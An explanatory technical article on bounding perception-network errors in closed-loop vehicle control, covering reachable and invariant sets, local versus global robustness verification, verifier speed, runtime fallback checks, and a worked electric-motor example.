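# Verifying perception neural networks inside closed-loop control: worst-case output bounds computed offline and safety checks at runtime

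## What does a perception network do in a control loop, and what would prove the loop safe?

A perception network is a neural network that turns a sensor reading, usually a camera image, into an estimate of some physical quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. A controller, often just a line of arithmetic, acts on that estimate. The action moves the car, and the camera takes a new image from the new position and feeds it to the network, forming a closed loop. Control theory has good tools for proving closed loops safe, but they need a limit on how wrong the measurements can be, and a trained network doesn't come with one. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) note that if the estimator in a camera-based cruise control were perfect, or had reasonable error bounds, the rest of the system would be a classical control problem.

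### Once round the loop

Consider a car that follows another and tries to hold a steady gap. Its state, x, is a short list of numbers, here the gap and the car's own speed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe one round of such a loop. The camera produces an image y, which depends on the state. The perception network F maps the image to an estimated state, x̂ = F(y). The controller multiplies the estimate by a fixed row of numbers K, and the result, u = Kx̂, is the acceleration it commands. The car holds that acceleration until the next image arrives, a tenth of a second later in the system that Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, went on to verify. By then the state has moved to

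x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k] + w[k]

where k counts control periods, the matrices A and B describe how the vehicle moves by itself and under the command, and w collects the disturbances, above all whatever the car in front does. The new state gives a new image, and the round starts again.

Designers also fix a safe set of states they are willing to accept, for instance all gaps and speeds within certain limits. The loop is safe if the state never leaves that set. The network's accuracy affects safety only through what the controller does with x̂.

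The estimation error, x̂ − x, has two parts. Let y be the clean image and ŷ the image that actually reaches the network, after noise or an attacker has changed each pixel by at most δ, the perturbation bound. The network then computes x̂ = F(ŷ), and

x̂ − x = [F(y) − x] + [F(ŷ) − F(y)].

The first bracket is the nominal error, which the network makes even on a clean image, and the second is the output deviation caused by the perturbation. Suppose the true gap is 20 m, and the network estimates 20.3 m from the clean image and 19.8 m from the perturbed one. The nominal error is +0.3 m and the deviation is −0.5 m, so they partly cancel and the final estimate is only 0.2 m too low. In other cases the two can have the same sign and add. If the nominal error can reach 0.3 m and the deviation can reach ε = 0.5 m, the controller analysis therefore has to allow for a total error bound η of 0.8 m.

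The split is useful because the two parts need different evidence. The deviation depends on the network alone, so a program can in principle bound it from the network's weights. The nominal error depends on how images relate to the real world, which can't be determined from the weights. Wang and colleagues assumed it away in their 2021 analysis and called bounding it very challenging in general.

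### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

A test set leaves out the images nobody collected, which is a problem for a proof, but feedback is a larger one. In a control loop, an error by the network shifts the car, so the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position, and the errors can accumulate. A test set misses this effect because the network's answer to one image doesn't change the next image.

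Recent evidence of this comes from end-to-end driving models, though these output a planned path rather than a distance and so mix perception with planning. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on ordinary turns. Four models succeeded on 86–95% of turns when scored on single plans made from recorded frames. When the same models drove themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames inside a junction when it started from the human driver's recorded positions, and on 12% when it carried on from its own. Rotating the car by only 4° at the junction entry, toward the side on which the model was vulnerable, made it fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while a sideways shift of 5 cm had almost no effect. On straight road, most of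 the models steered a drifting car back.

Some offline scores rank driving models reasonably well, but a good score does not rule out unsafe driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found no significant rank correlation between a model's average path error and its closed-loop driving score (−0.36 over seven models). For a newer offline score, which checks for collisions and leaving the road, the correlation was 0.90 over eight models. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) presents sets of wrong perception outputs that score highly on common metrics but still make a simulated car break driving rules.

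### Reachable sets and invariant sets

A proof has to cover every error within the bound and every disturbance, in every order in which they might come. One dimension is enough to show how. Let x be the surplus of the gap over the desired gap, in metres. In each period the controller closes half of the surplus it estimates, so u = −0.5x̂, and the car in front can change the gap by at most 0.6 m. Write e for the estimation error and keep the 0.8 m from above:

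x[k+1] = x[k] − 0.5(x[k] + e) + w = 0.5x[k] − 0.5e + w, with |e| ≤ 0.8 and |w| ≤ 0.6.

Error and disturbance together can change the surplus by at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 m in one period. If the surplus starts at zero, it lies in [−1, 1] after one period, in [−1.5, 1.5] after two and in [−1.75, 1.75] after three. Each interval is a reachable set, which contains all the states the system could be in at that time. If none of the three contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for those three periods. The calculation has the same form with several state variables. Wang and colleagues do it for linear loops using the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of another.

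Reachable sets computed period by period cover only a finite number of periods. An interval that the surplus never leaves covers all of them, and [−2, 2] is one. If the surplus starts in this interval, its magnitude after one period is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so it stays inside under every allowed error and disturbance. The same argument applies to each later period, which makes [−2, 2] a robust invariant set. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) gives the general condition that every state reachable in one step from the set lies in the set, and the set lies inside the constraints. If the safe set is [−3, 3], a car that starts within [−2, 2] stays safe in every period, provided the 0.8 m figure is right.

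The same arithmetic gives the loop's error tolerance. With a total error bound η, the push in one period is 0.5η + 0.6, and the smallest invariant interval reaches twice that, η + 1.2. It fits inside the safe set [−3, 3] as long as η is at most 1.8 m, so the tolerance is 1.8 m. At η = 2 m, the smallest invariant interval reaches 3.2 m, so the safe set contains no invariant interval. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies this breakdown more generally and derives formulas for disturbances so large that no controller could keep a linear system within its limits.

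The tolerable estimation error is a property of the loop, not of the network. Suppose a gentler controller closes only a tenth of the estimated surplus per period. The push from the estimation error falls to 0.08 m, but the loop corrects so much more slowly that the smallest invariant interval grows to 6.8 m on either side. The car is now unsafe, even though the network and its errors haven't changed.

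### Local and global robustness

The controller analysis needs a value for η, and for that it needs ε, the output-deviation bound. Researchers define such a bound in two ways. Local robustness concerns one given image y₀. The network is locally robust there if

|F(ŷ) − F(y₀)| ≤ ε for every ŷ with ‖ŷ − y₀‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single pixel. (For networks that assign labels, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same.) Global robustness concerns a whole input domain X, which is a set of images and not of states. In the definition that Wang and colleagues used in 2022, an output of the network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in X if

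|F(ŷ) − F(y)| ≤ ε for all y and ŷ in X with ‖ŷ − y‖∞ ≤ δ.

The formulas are nearly the same, but the local one fixes y₀ and varies only ŷ, while the global one varies both. Checking global robustness therefore means comparing two runs of the network over all admissible pairs of inputs, which is why Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify it as a relational property in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*.

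Consider a camera with a single pixel, whose brightness y runs from 0 to 1, and the "network" F(y) = y². If y can change by up to δ = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.01 around y₀ = 0 and by at most 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11 around y₀ = 0.5. The largest change anywhere in the domain is 0.19, between y = 0.9 and y = 1. The global bound is therefore ε = 0.19, which is 19 times the largest possible change around y₀ = 0. If the domain runs from 0 to 2 instead, the bound rises to 0.39, so a global bound means little unless its domain is stated.

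Actual networks behave the same way. Wang and colleagues analyze a toy network with two inputs and three neurons. With δ = 0.1, its output moves by at most 0.125 around the input (0, 0) and by as much as 0.2 elsewhere in the domain. For example, the inputs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) give outputs of 0.45 and 0.65.

### Sound bounds and failed proofs

Exact values of ε are hard to compute for anything larger than a toy example, so most methods compute an over-approximation, which is a bound or set that contains the true one and may be larger. An analysis is sound if it never understates the danger, though it may overstate it. For example, the slope of F(y) = y² on [0, 1] is never more than 2, so a change of 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.2. This bound is sound, and it is 0.01 above the true maximum of 0.19. Testing a thousand random pairs of inputs at most 0.1 apart would give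 a number no higher than 0.19 and probably a little lower. That number is useful, but it isn't a sound bound because it can understate the maximum.

Now suppose the controller can tolerate a deviation of 0.195. The loop is safe, but the bound of 0.2 is too loose to prove it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verifier complete if it never raises this kind of false alarm. Fast verifiers are usually incomplete, so a failed proof from one of them is not evidence that the loop is unsafe. It then makes sense to compute a tighter bound or look for a real counterexample. Fukuda and colleagues point out that if the verifier offers a pair of images as a counterexample, one can run both through the network to check whether it is real.

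Over-approximation can also compound from one step to the next. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) compares six ways of computing reachable sets for a simple simulated system controlled by a small network. Two of them first bounded the network's output and then applied the extremes at every state, which produced sets with about 70,000 and 650,000 times the area of the region that sampled runs reached. The best method analysed the network and dynamics together, and its set had about 13 times that area. The equation for the car's gap avoids the worst of this, because the controller still responds to the true x and only the error e is set to its worst value.

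### Why a neuron needs a yes/no variable

Many tools that compute ε use a general-purpose optimiser. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those unknowns. Computers can solve very large linear programs quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the unknowns to be whole numbers, often 0 or 1.

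Most of a neural network is weighted sums already. The exception is the activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns a neuron's incoming sum z into r = max(0, z). Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, and linear constraints alone cannot describe a line with a bend in it, because they would also admit the points between the two arms. The remedy is a variable a that records which arm applies. If z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) encodes the neuron as

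r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ U·a, r ≤ z − L(1 − a), with a either 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces r to equal z. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is fast to solve but gives loose bounds. With L = −1 and U = 1, for example, it allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the real neuron gives 0. The linear program still allows every true behaviour of the network, so the resulting bound is sound.

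Solvers combine the two through branch and bound. They solve the loose version, pick a yes/no variable, split the problem into its two cases and repeat, discarding cases that cannot affect the answer. This gives exact answers, but each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that even the common local robustness question is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. The global question needs twice as many yes/no variables, because the program must contain two copies of the network, one for each image of the pair.

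## Why not verify the network afresh for every image?

A car only has to handle the images it actually encounters, and the bound around one image is often much smaller than the bound over the whole input domain. One could therefore skip the global bound and analyse the network again each time an image arrives. Wang and colleagues formalised this problem in 2021. At time t, the car has an image whose pixels may each be off by up to δ, and the same limit holds for every image until time t + T. The problem is to decide, given the perception network and the controller, whether the state stays in the safe set throughout the next T seconds.

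Their solution has two stages. The first analyzes the network around the current image to get the error bound η, which leaves out the nominal error. The second computes reachable sets period by period, as in the previous section, starting from every state that fits the image. Both stages can run again when a new image arrives.

### From one image to a range of estimates

The network analysis starts from a box of images, in which each pixel may differ from the current image by up to δ, and has to find the range of outputs the network can produce for them. The toy network from the previous section is small enough to analyze by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b) and h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a), and the output max(0, h₁ − h₂). In this example, the current image is (0, 0) and δ = 0.1.

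The program first computes interval bounds by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time, treating each neuron separately. Both hidden neurons receive a sum between −0.15 and 0.15, so each outputs a value between 0 and 0.15, and the network's output lies between 0 and 0.15. This takes almost no time, but the bounds are loose because they combine h₁ = 0.15 with h₂ = 0, and no single input produces both.

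Next, the program replaces the bend in each ReLU with linear constraints and solves a linear program. Unlike the intervals, the linear program accounts for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same a and b. The upper bound falls to about 0.144.

In the last step, refinement, the verifier selects certain neurons as important and recomputes their ranges more precisely, using either a linear program or a mixed-integer one that restores some of the yes/no variables. To save time, each of these programs covers only the few layers just before the chosen neuron. The toy network has only two layers, so restoring the yes/no variables gives the true maximum of 0.125. In a deep network, this limit leaves out some of the links between distant layers, so the bound is still sound but may be looser than one from analyzing the whole network. Users can repeat the refinement if time allows.

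### What the bounds looked like on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the network analysis on three small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Each network takes a 28 × 28 greyscale image and has two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across the image) followed by two fully connected layers. The networks differ only in the activation function after the last layer. Because a controller needs a continuous quantity rather than a label, the experiment treated the last layer's numerical output before classification as the "state". The analysis allowed each pixel to vary by ±0.01 and was tested on 100 images from the standard MNIST collection.

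| Final activation | Range of the "state" | Average error bounds | Largest error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

The average bounds look usable, but for the worst images the bound is 15% to 23% of the network's output range. On a distance scale from 0 to 100 m, that would be a bound of 15 to 23 m on the error caused by a barely visible change to the image. Wang and colleagues think the over-approximation is the likely cause. That is plausible, but they did not also search for perturbations that actually shift the output this far, so the experiment can't show how much of the bound is slack.

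The experiment also stopped at the network's output. The researchers tested the control half of the method on a separate system, a simulated electric motor, and assumed an error bound for it. They attributed the separation to a lack of suitable examples and to the efficiency of the approach, and they gave no running times. Neither test involved a car, camera or moving object, so although the 2021 results show that each half can work, the complete runtime check was not tested.

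### Is it still too slow?

By 2022 the same group had turned to a bound computed offline. Wang and colleagues explained that a runtime check would need a local analysis for each input the system "encounters or may encounter", and that such analyses typically take too much computing time. Faster tools can reduce the computing time, but they can't help with inputs the system may encounter later, because the camera hasn't taken those images yet.

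Each verification would have to finish within one control period, which is 100 ms in the car-following system and 20 ms in the motor example. The best current evidence on verification speed comes from an annual competition between verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, most of which ran on rented servers with a 24 GB graphics processor. A typical task is to check whether a classifier is locally robust at a given image, and checking the robustness of an estimated distance takes much the same form.

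The smallest well-known networks in the competition produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. They have 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, and take no image. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered all 186 questions about them. Excluding startup time, most of its proofs took between 1.4 and 2.5 seconds, the easiest took about 0.26 seconds, and one took 12.9. Another tool, nnenum, proved a few of the properties in less than 0.1 seconds, which would fit into a control period, but needed 77.5 seconds for another. These questions cover fairly wide regions of the input space, so a small box around one point might be easier to verify. Still, a control loop needs every answer by a deadline, and times that vary this much are awkward even for networks this small.

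The competition's time limits give a rough idea of how long it can take to verify an image network. This table gives the average limit for each set of questions, where an answer can be either a proof or a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | about 2 minutes | 100% |
| Small fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 seconds | 84% |
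| Indoor object recognition under tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (32 × 32 pixels) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 89% |
| VGG16 classifier (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 100% |

Many of the answers will have come well before the time limit. The competition does little to reveal how much sooner, because an answer after one second earns the same points as one after 99. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped the bonus for speed that year. But 20% of the CIFAR-100 questions were still open after 100 seconds, which is a thousand control periods of 100 ms. The proposers of the set with the 30-second limit chose it to encourage fast verification,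 which suggests that 30 seconds counts as fast in this field.

The choice of questions also affects these figures, in both directions. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude every image that a single quick pass could verify, so an ordinary image is easier to verify than the table suggests. The VGG16 set includes questions in which only one pixel changes, which helps explain how a tool can handle a network with 138 million parameters.

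A less selective test gives a better idea of how often a verifier runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. For each classifier, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 5% of all the tasks, and on 14% for the worst classifier. If a car took ten images per second and they were as hard to verify as these, the verifier would fail to settle about one image every two seconds, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

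So the 2022 claim still holds for exact answers about networks that read camera images, at least those with about half a million parameters or more. For networks with a few hundred neurons and a handful of inputs, the answer now sometimes arrives in time, but unpredictably. The claim is weakest for incomplete bounds that take little compute. These involve no search, so their running times are fairly predictable, but they fail to prove some safe images safe.

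Verification is getting faster, but probably not by enough to change this soon. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a new technique in α,β-CROWN cut total running time by more than half on one family of control problems. Going from 100 seconds to 100 milliseconds would take about ten such halvings. Progress is hard to predict, however, because Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, took only two months to develop with an AI coding assistant.

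### The images that the camera has not taken yet

Even if verification were instantaneous, bounding the error on the current image would not be enough, because a reachable set for the next T seconds also needs a bound for every later image in that time. The 2021 calculation uses the same η in each period. Wang and colleagues note that if η comes from a set of images around the current one, the verification must also show that every image up to time t + T stays in that set.

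A camera on a moving car will rarely meet this condition if the set is small. In their later work the group allowed each pixel to change by 2/255, which is less than 1% of the brightness scale. When the car ahead comes slightly closer, its outline moves across the image, and a pixel on the outline can change from dark bodywork to bright road. The next image is then outside the set around the current one, even with no noise and no attacker. A larger set could include every view the car might have during the next T seconds, but building it requires a model of what the camera would see from each possible position, in any light and traffic. A larger set would also lose the small bound that made the plan attractive.

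In the one-dimensional loop from the previous section, checking only the current image guarantees safety for just one period. The surplus gap starts at zero and is safe between −3 and 3 m. Suppose the verifier proves that the current estimation error is at most 0.3 m. After one period, the surplus is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.75 m in either direction, which is safe. But the check doesn't limit the error on the next image. If that error is 5 m, the surplus can reach 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.6, or about 3.5 m, which is outside the safe set after two periods.

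Checking the second image before acting on it would catch this error, but the car would also need a fallback controller that can keep it safe without the network's estimate, from any state it may have reached by then. With such a fallback, checking one period at a time can be enough, and unknown future images largely stop being a problem. The designers must instead prove that the fallback keeps the car safe and that each check finishes on time.

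### Switching to a fallback in simulation

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, applied this arrangement to a small simulated robot, a Turtlebot, using POLAR-Express, a tool that computes reachable sets for systems with a neural controller. The robot had to turn left in a walled area in a simulation built on ROS2, a common software framework for robots. Its controller was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on 100 expert runs without obstacles. The experimenters then put obstacles in the robot's way that the network had no information about.

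Every 0.2 seconds, the tool computed the set of positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps if the network kept control. If this set touched an obstacle detected by the robot's laser scanner, a fallback controller took over and steered around the obstacle at a fixed distance. The checks continued, and the network regained control once its reachable set was clear. This worked with one obstacle and with several.

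On a laptop, the ten-step check fitted into the 0.2 seconds as long as the polynomials in the calculation had degree three or less. Looking 15 steps ahead took 0.26 seconds and missed the deadline. A longer horizon also made the robot more cautious, because over-approximation builds up with every step. The fallback was in control for 27% of the time with ten steps and 32% with thirty. Yang and colleagues judged the timings by their average over ten runs, but a guarantee would have to cover the slowest case. They also assumed, without proof, that the fallback is safe.

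This check can look ahead mainly because the network's inputs are the robot's position and heading, three numbers supplied by a separate localisation program, rather than images. The equations of motion predict these numbers for the next step, so the tool can compute the range of the network's future inputs. For a camera network, the equations predict the car's next position but not the image the camera will capture there. The study also assumes that the localised position is the true starting point, so it leaves out the estimation error that a perception analysis is supposed to bound.

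### Cheap checks first

Another way to save time is to run an exact verifier only when faster checks are inconclusive. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022) propose combining three kinds of checker in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*. An over-approximate checker looks for a quick proof that the input is robust, and an under-approximate one looks for a proof that it is not. If neither finds one, an exact checker is run. This last step is meant to prevent unnecessary alarms, because an autonomous vehicle that keeps entering its fail-safe mode is of little use.

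Their main result is how often the exact check had to run, rather than how long it took. In two case studies, it was rarely needed. The 2026 competition suggests that this depends heavily on the network. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bounds that are quick to compute, with no exact check to fall back on. It settled 149 of 150 questions about malware classifiers, but only 92 of 186 about aircraft collision avoidance. On 60 questions about hard image classifiers trained for provable robustness, it found 11 counterexamples and proved no properties.

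Even if the exact check is rare, it determines the worst-case delay. Suppose the fast checks take 10 ms, and one image in a thousand also needs an exact check that takes 10 seconds. The average is only 20 ms per image, but at ten images per second the car encounters such an image about every 100 seconds and then has to wait 100 control periods. It could treat an unfinished check as an alarm and switch to its fallback, but that would bring back some of the unnecessary alarms that the exact check was meant to prevent. A cascade therefore suits a vehicle that can tolerate an occasional unnecessary stop. Like a single local verifier, it certifies only the current image.

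### Certificates guessed by a network and checked by a solver

The time limit is easier to meet if most of the computation happens before the vehicle moves. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov et al., 2024) does this for the motion of the vehicle. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative on all the starting states and positive on all the unsafe ones. Wherever B is zero, it must also be decreasing as the system moves. No path from a starting state can then reach an unsafe one, because B would have to increase through zero along the way.

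For a one-dimensional system that moves according to dx/dt = −x, the function B(x) = x² − 4 is such a certificate if the system starts between −2 and 2 and everything beyond is unsafe. At x = 2 and x = −2, B changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −8, so the state moves back inwards. This check takes one line, but finding a suitable B for a realistic vehicle is much harder, and the time it takes is hard to predict. For a simulated car, the tool FOSSIL took between 0.11 and 160 seconds, failed to finish within 200 seconds in three cases out of 100, and produced a valid certificate within the required 2 seconds in only 78% of cases.

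Abate and colleagues therefore used FOSSIL to produce 5,414 valid certificates offline and trained a neural network to predict the coefficients of B from the set of starting states. The offline work took 10 hours on a standard laptop. While the car drives, the network predicts a certificate and a solver checks it. Each round of the planning loop took about 0.03 seconds, and extracting and verifying a certificate took less than 0.7 seconds. The share of valid certificates within 2 seconds rose from 78% to 99%. If the solver rejects a certificate, the car tries a safer command, and if that can't be verified either, it stops. The network's predictions don't have to be reliable, because a bad one leads at worst to an unnecessary stop.

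Each certificate takes 0.7 seconds, so the method suits a planner that decides every 2 seconds but not a loop that runs every 100 ms. The guarantee also holds only while the car stays inside a region the program worked out from simulated paths. This loop has no perception network either. The program allows for sensing errors by enlarging the box of starting states around the car's estimated position, but someone has to specify the margin. For a car that measures distance with a camera and a neural network, the margin has to be at least η.

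## How can a bound computed in advance replace the runtime check?

A runtime check applies to one particular image, so it cannot run until the camera has captured that image. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed covering all images at once, before the vehicle drives. A program computes the largest change that a bounded perturbation can cause in the network's output anywhere in the input domain, and the controller's safety analysis uses that number in place of the network.

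### The argument in four steps

1. Prove offline that the network's output changes by at most ε whenever each pixel changes by at most δ, for every pair of images in the input domain X. This step assumes that every image the camera will deliver, clean or perturbed, lies in X, and that no pixel is ever off by more than δ.
2. Add the largest nominal error to ε. The sum is η, and the estimated state is never further than η from the true one. This step assumes a limit on the nominal error that holds for every clean image the vehicle will meet.
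3. Take the camera and the network out of the model of the loop and write x̂ = x + e instead, where e can be anything between −η and η and can change in every period. This step assumes that the estimate depends on the current image alone.
4. Prove that the controller keeps the state in the safe set for every sequence of such errors. This step assumes that the equations of motion are right, that the disturbances stay within a known set W, and that the vehicle starts in a state the proof covers.

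The third step makes the problem tractable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that a safety argument of this kind needs only a bound on the perception error, not a model of how images turn into estimates. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) add in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that any estimator can be described this way if the error bounds are wide enough, though wide bounds make the analysis more conservative.

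The third step assumes that the same error bound η holds at every moment. This is true for a network that processes one image at a time, because it has no memory. But many vehicles pass their measurements through a filter that combines the latest one with earlier ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) warns that the error of such an estimator keeps changing as it reacts to new measurements, so a margin that covers the error at one moment may not cover it over the whole horizon. Engineers who put a filter after the network would have to bound the filter's error too, or include the filter in the system they analyse.

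### Why the bound covers images nobody has seen

The result from step 1 holds for every image in X, including any unlike anything in the car's training data. If the car later meets such an image, the result already applies, so nobody has to predict the image in advance or analyse it on arrival.

A bound computed around the current image covers later images only if they stay near it. A bound computed over the whole domain X covers all later images, assuming only that the camera never delivers one outside X.

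How hard this assumption is to justify depends on X. If X contains every possible combination of pixel values, the assumption holds automatically, because the camera can't produce an image outside X. But then ε must also hold for images of pure static, which can make it larger than any road scene would require. If X contains only plausible road scenes, ε may be smaller, but someone has to justify assuming that the camera will produce only such images.

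No choice of X bounds the nominal error. A picture of an unusual lorry may lie in X, and the network may give nearly the same estimate for every slightly altered copy of it, so that ε holds. That estimate can still be 10 m off. Step 1 therefore covers unseen images only for the ε part of η. The nominal error has to be bounded another way, usually from measurements on a data set.

### Adding sets instead of numbers

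For a linear loop, the fourth step is a short calculation. The controller computes u = Kx̂ = K(x + e). Putting this into the equation of motion gives

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + BK(x[k] + e[k]) + Ew[k] = (A + BK)x[k] + BKe[k] + Ew[k],

where A and B describe the motion over one whole control period, and E converts a disturbance during that period into a change of state. The equation gives one next state for one state, one error and one disturbance. To cover all of them together, Wang and colleagues in 2021 replaced each by the set of its possible values:

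X(k+1) = (A + BK)X(k) ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW.

X(k), written with the period in brackets, is the set of states the system could be in after k periods, not the input domain. The minus sign comes from defining the error as x − x̂ and doesn't affect an interval that is symmetric about zero.

The symbol ⊕ is the Minkowski sum from the first section. For intervals, it adds the lower endpoints and adds the upper endpoints, so [1, 2] ⊕ [−0.4, 0.4] = [0.6, 2.4]. In the plane, the Minkowski sum of a square and a small disc is a larger square with rounded corners. The one-dimensional car example used the same recursion, which in this notation is X(k+1) = 0.5X(k) ⊕ [−0.4, 0.4] ⊕ [−0.6, 0.6].

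With more state variables, the size of the set's description becomes a practical concern. The sum of two polygons usually has more corners than either one, and *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that repeated sums can make the description prohibitively large. A common remedy is the zonotope, a symmetric shape that a program stores as a centre and a list of directions. To add two zonotopes, the program adds their centres and joins their lists. When the list gets too long, the program encloses the shape in a slightly larger zonotope with fewer directions.

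The recursion gives only the states at the sampling instants, and a vehicle could leave the safe set and return between two of them. The 2014 work also describes a fix for this, which is to estimate how far the state can stray between samples and enlarge each set by a ball of that radius.

### Recomputing on the road or computing once

While the vehicle drives, a program can use the recursion to check each new estimate x̂. The true state is within η of x̂, so the program starts from X(0) = x̂ ⊕ [−η, η] and applies the recursion T times. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe at the next T sampling instants. This is the second stage of the 2021 runtime check, with a constant replacing the slow first stage. It takes little computation because it no longer involves the network. With two state variables, each step multiplies a few vectors by 2 × 2 matrices and adds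 the results.

They can also do all the work beforehand by finding a robust invariant set, which is a set Ω inside the safe set that satisfies

(A + BK)Ω ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW ⊆ Ω.

While the assumptions hold, a vehicle that starts in Ω needs no reachability calculation on the road.

Starting from the single state zero and applying the recursion indefinitely gives the smallest such set. In the one-dimensional example, errors and disturbances push the car by up to 1 m per period, and the controller halves each push in every later period. The total approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 m, so the smallest invariant set is [−2, 2]. With several state variables, the result is an infinite Minkowski sum, which can be computed exactly only in special cases, according to *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020).

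Programs compute a slightly larger invariant set instead. In *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015), the designer chooses the directions of the set's faces, and one linear program then finds the smallest invariant set with faces in those directions. If no such set exists, the linear program has no finite optimum, so the designer knows to try other directions. The method requires a stable loop, meaning that its state returns to zero when nothing disturbs it.

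The smallest invariant set also determines whether a proof of this type is possible. *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (2021) cites the result that the constraints contain an invariant set if and only if they contain the smallest one.

### A motor with four controllers

Wang and colleagues tried the runtime version in 2021 on a simulated electric motor, with an assumed value of η. The state consists of the shaft speed ω and the current i, and the controller sets the voltage u:

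dω/dt = −10ω + i + w₁
di/dt = −0.02ω − 2i + 2u + w₂

The motor is safe while both ω and i stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller acts every 20 ms, and the disturbances w₁ and w₂ lie within ±0.05. The initial estimate of both variables is 0.45, with an error of at most 0.05, so each true value lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers computed 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, for each of four controllers.

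The gains and the 15-step results in this table come from the paper. The last column comes from applying one step of the recursion to the corners of the safe box.

| Controller | Gain on speed | Gain on current | 15 steps from (0.45, 0.45), η = 0.05 | Is the whole safe box invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3150 | −2.5255 | verified | yes |
| 2 | 1.9249 | −0.2608 | not verified | no |
| 3 | −3.9975 | 0.0501 | verified | no |
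| 4 | 1.1112 | −1.7833 | verified | yes |

All four controllers are stable, so each brings the motor back to zero if undisturbed. Controller 2 still fails, and over-approximation is not the cause. Suppose the estimate is (0.45, 0.45) and the true state is (0.5, 0.5), which is consistent with that estimate. Controller 2 has a positive gain on speed, so it responds to the estimate with a forward voltage of 0.75. Even without any disturbance, the current rises to 0.51 after 20 ms, which is outside the safe box.

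The recursion gives 0.518, slightly above the true worst case of 0.511 with disturbances. The difference is harmless here and arises because the recursion lets the error vary freely in the first period, even though the controller's first command is already known.

A verified controller may still be unsafe from some starting points in the box. Controller 3 passed from (0.45, 0.45), but if the motor starts at a speed of −0.5 with a current of 0.5, the current reaches 0.56 one period later, even with no error. Conversely, controller 2 is safe if the motor starts at rest. The current then never exceeds about 0.13, the largest current in the smallest invariant set.

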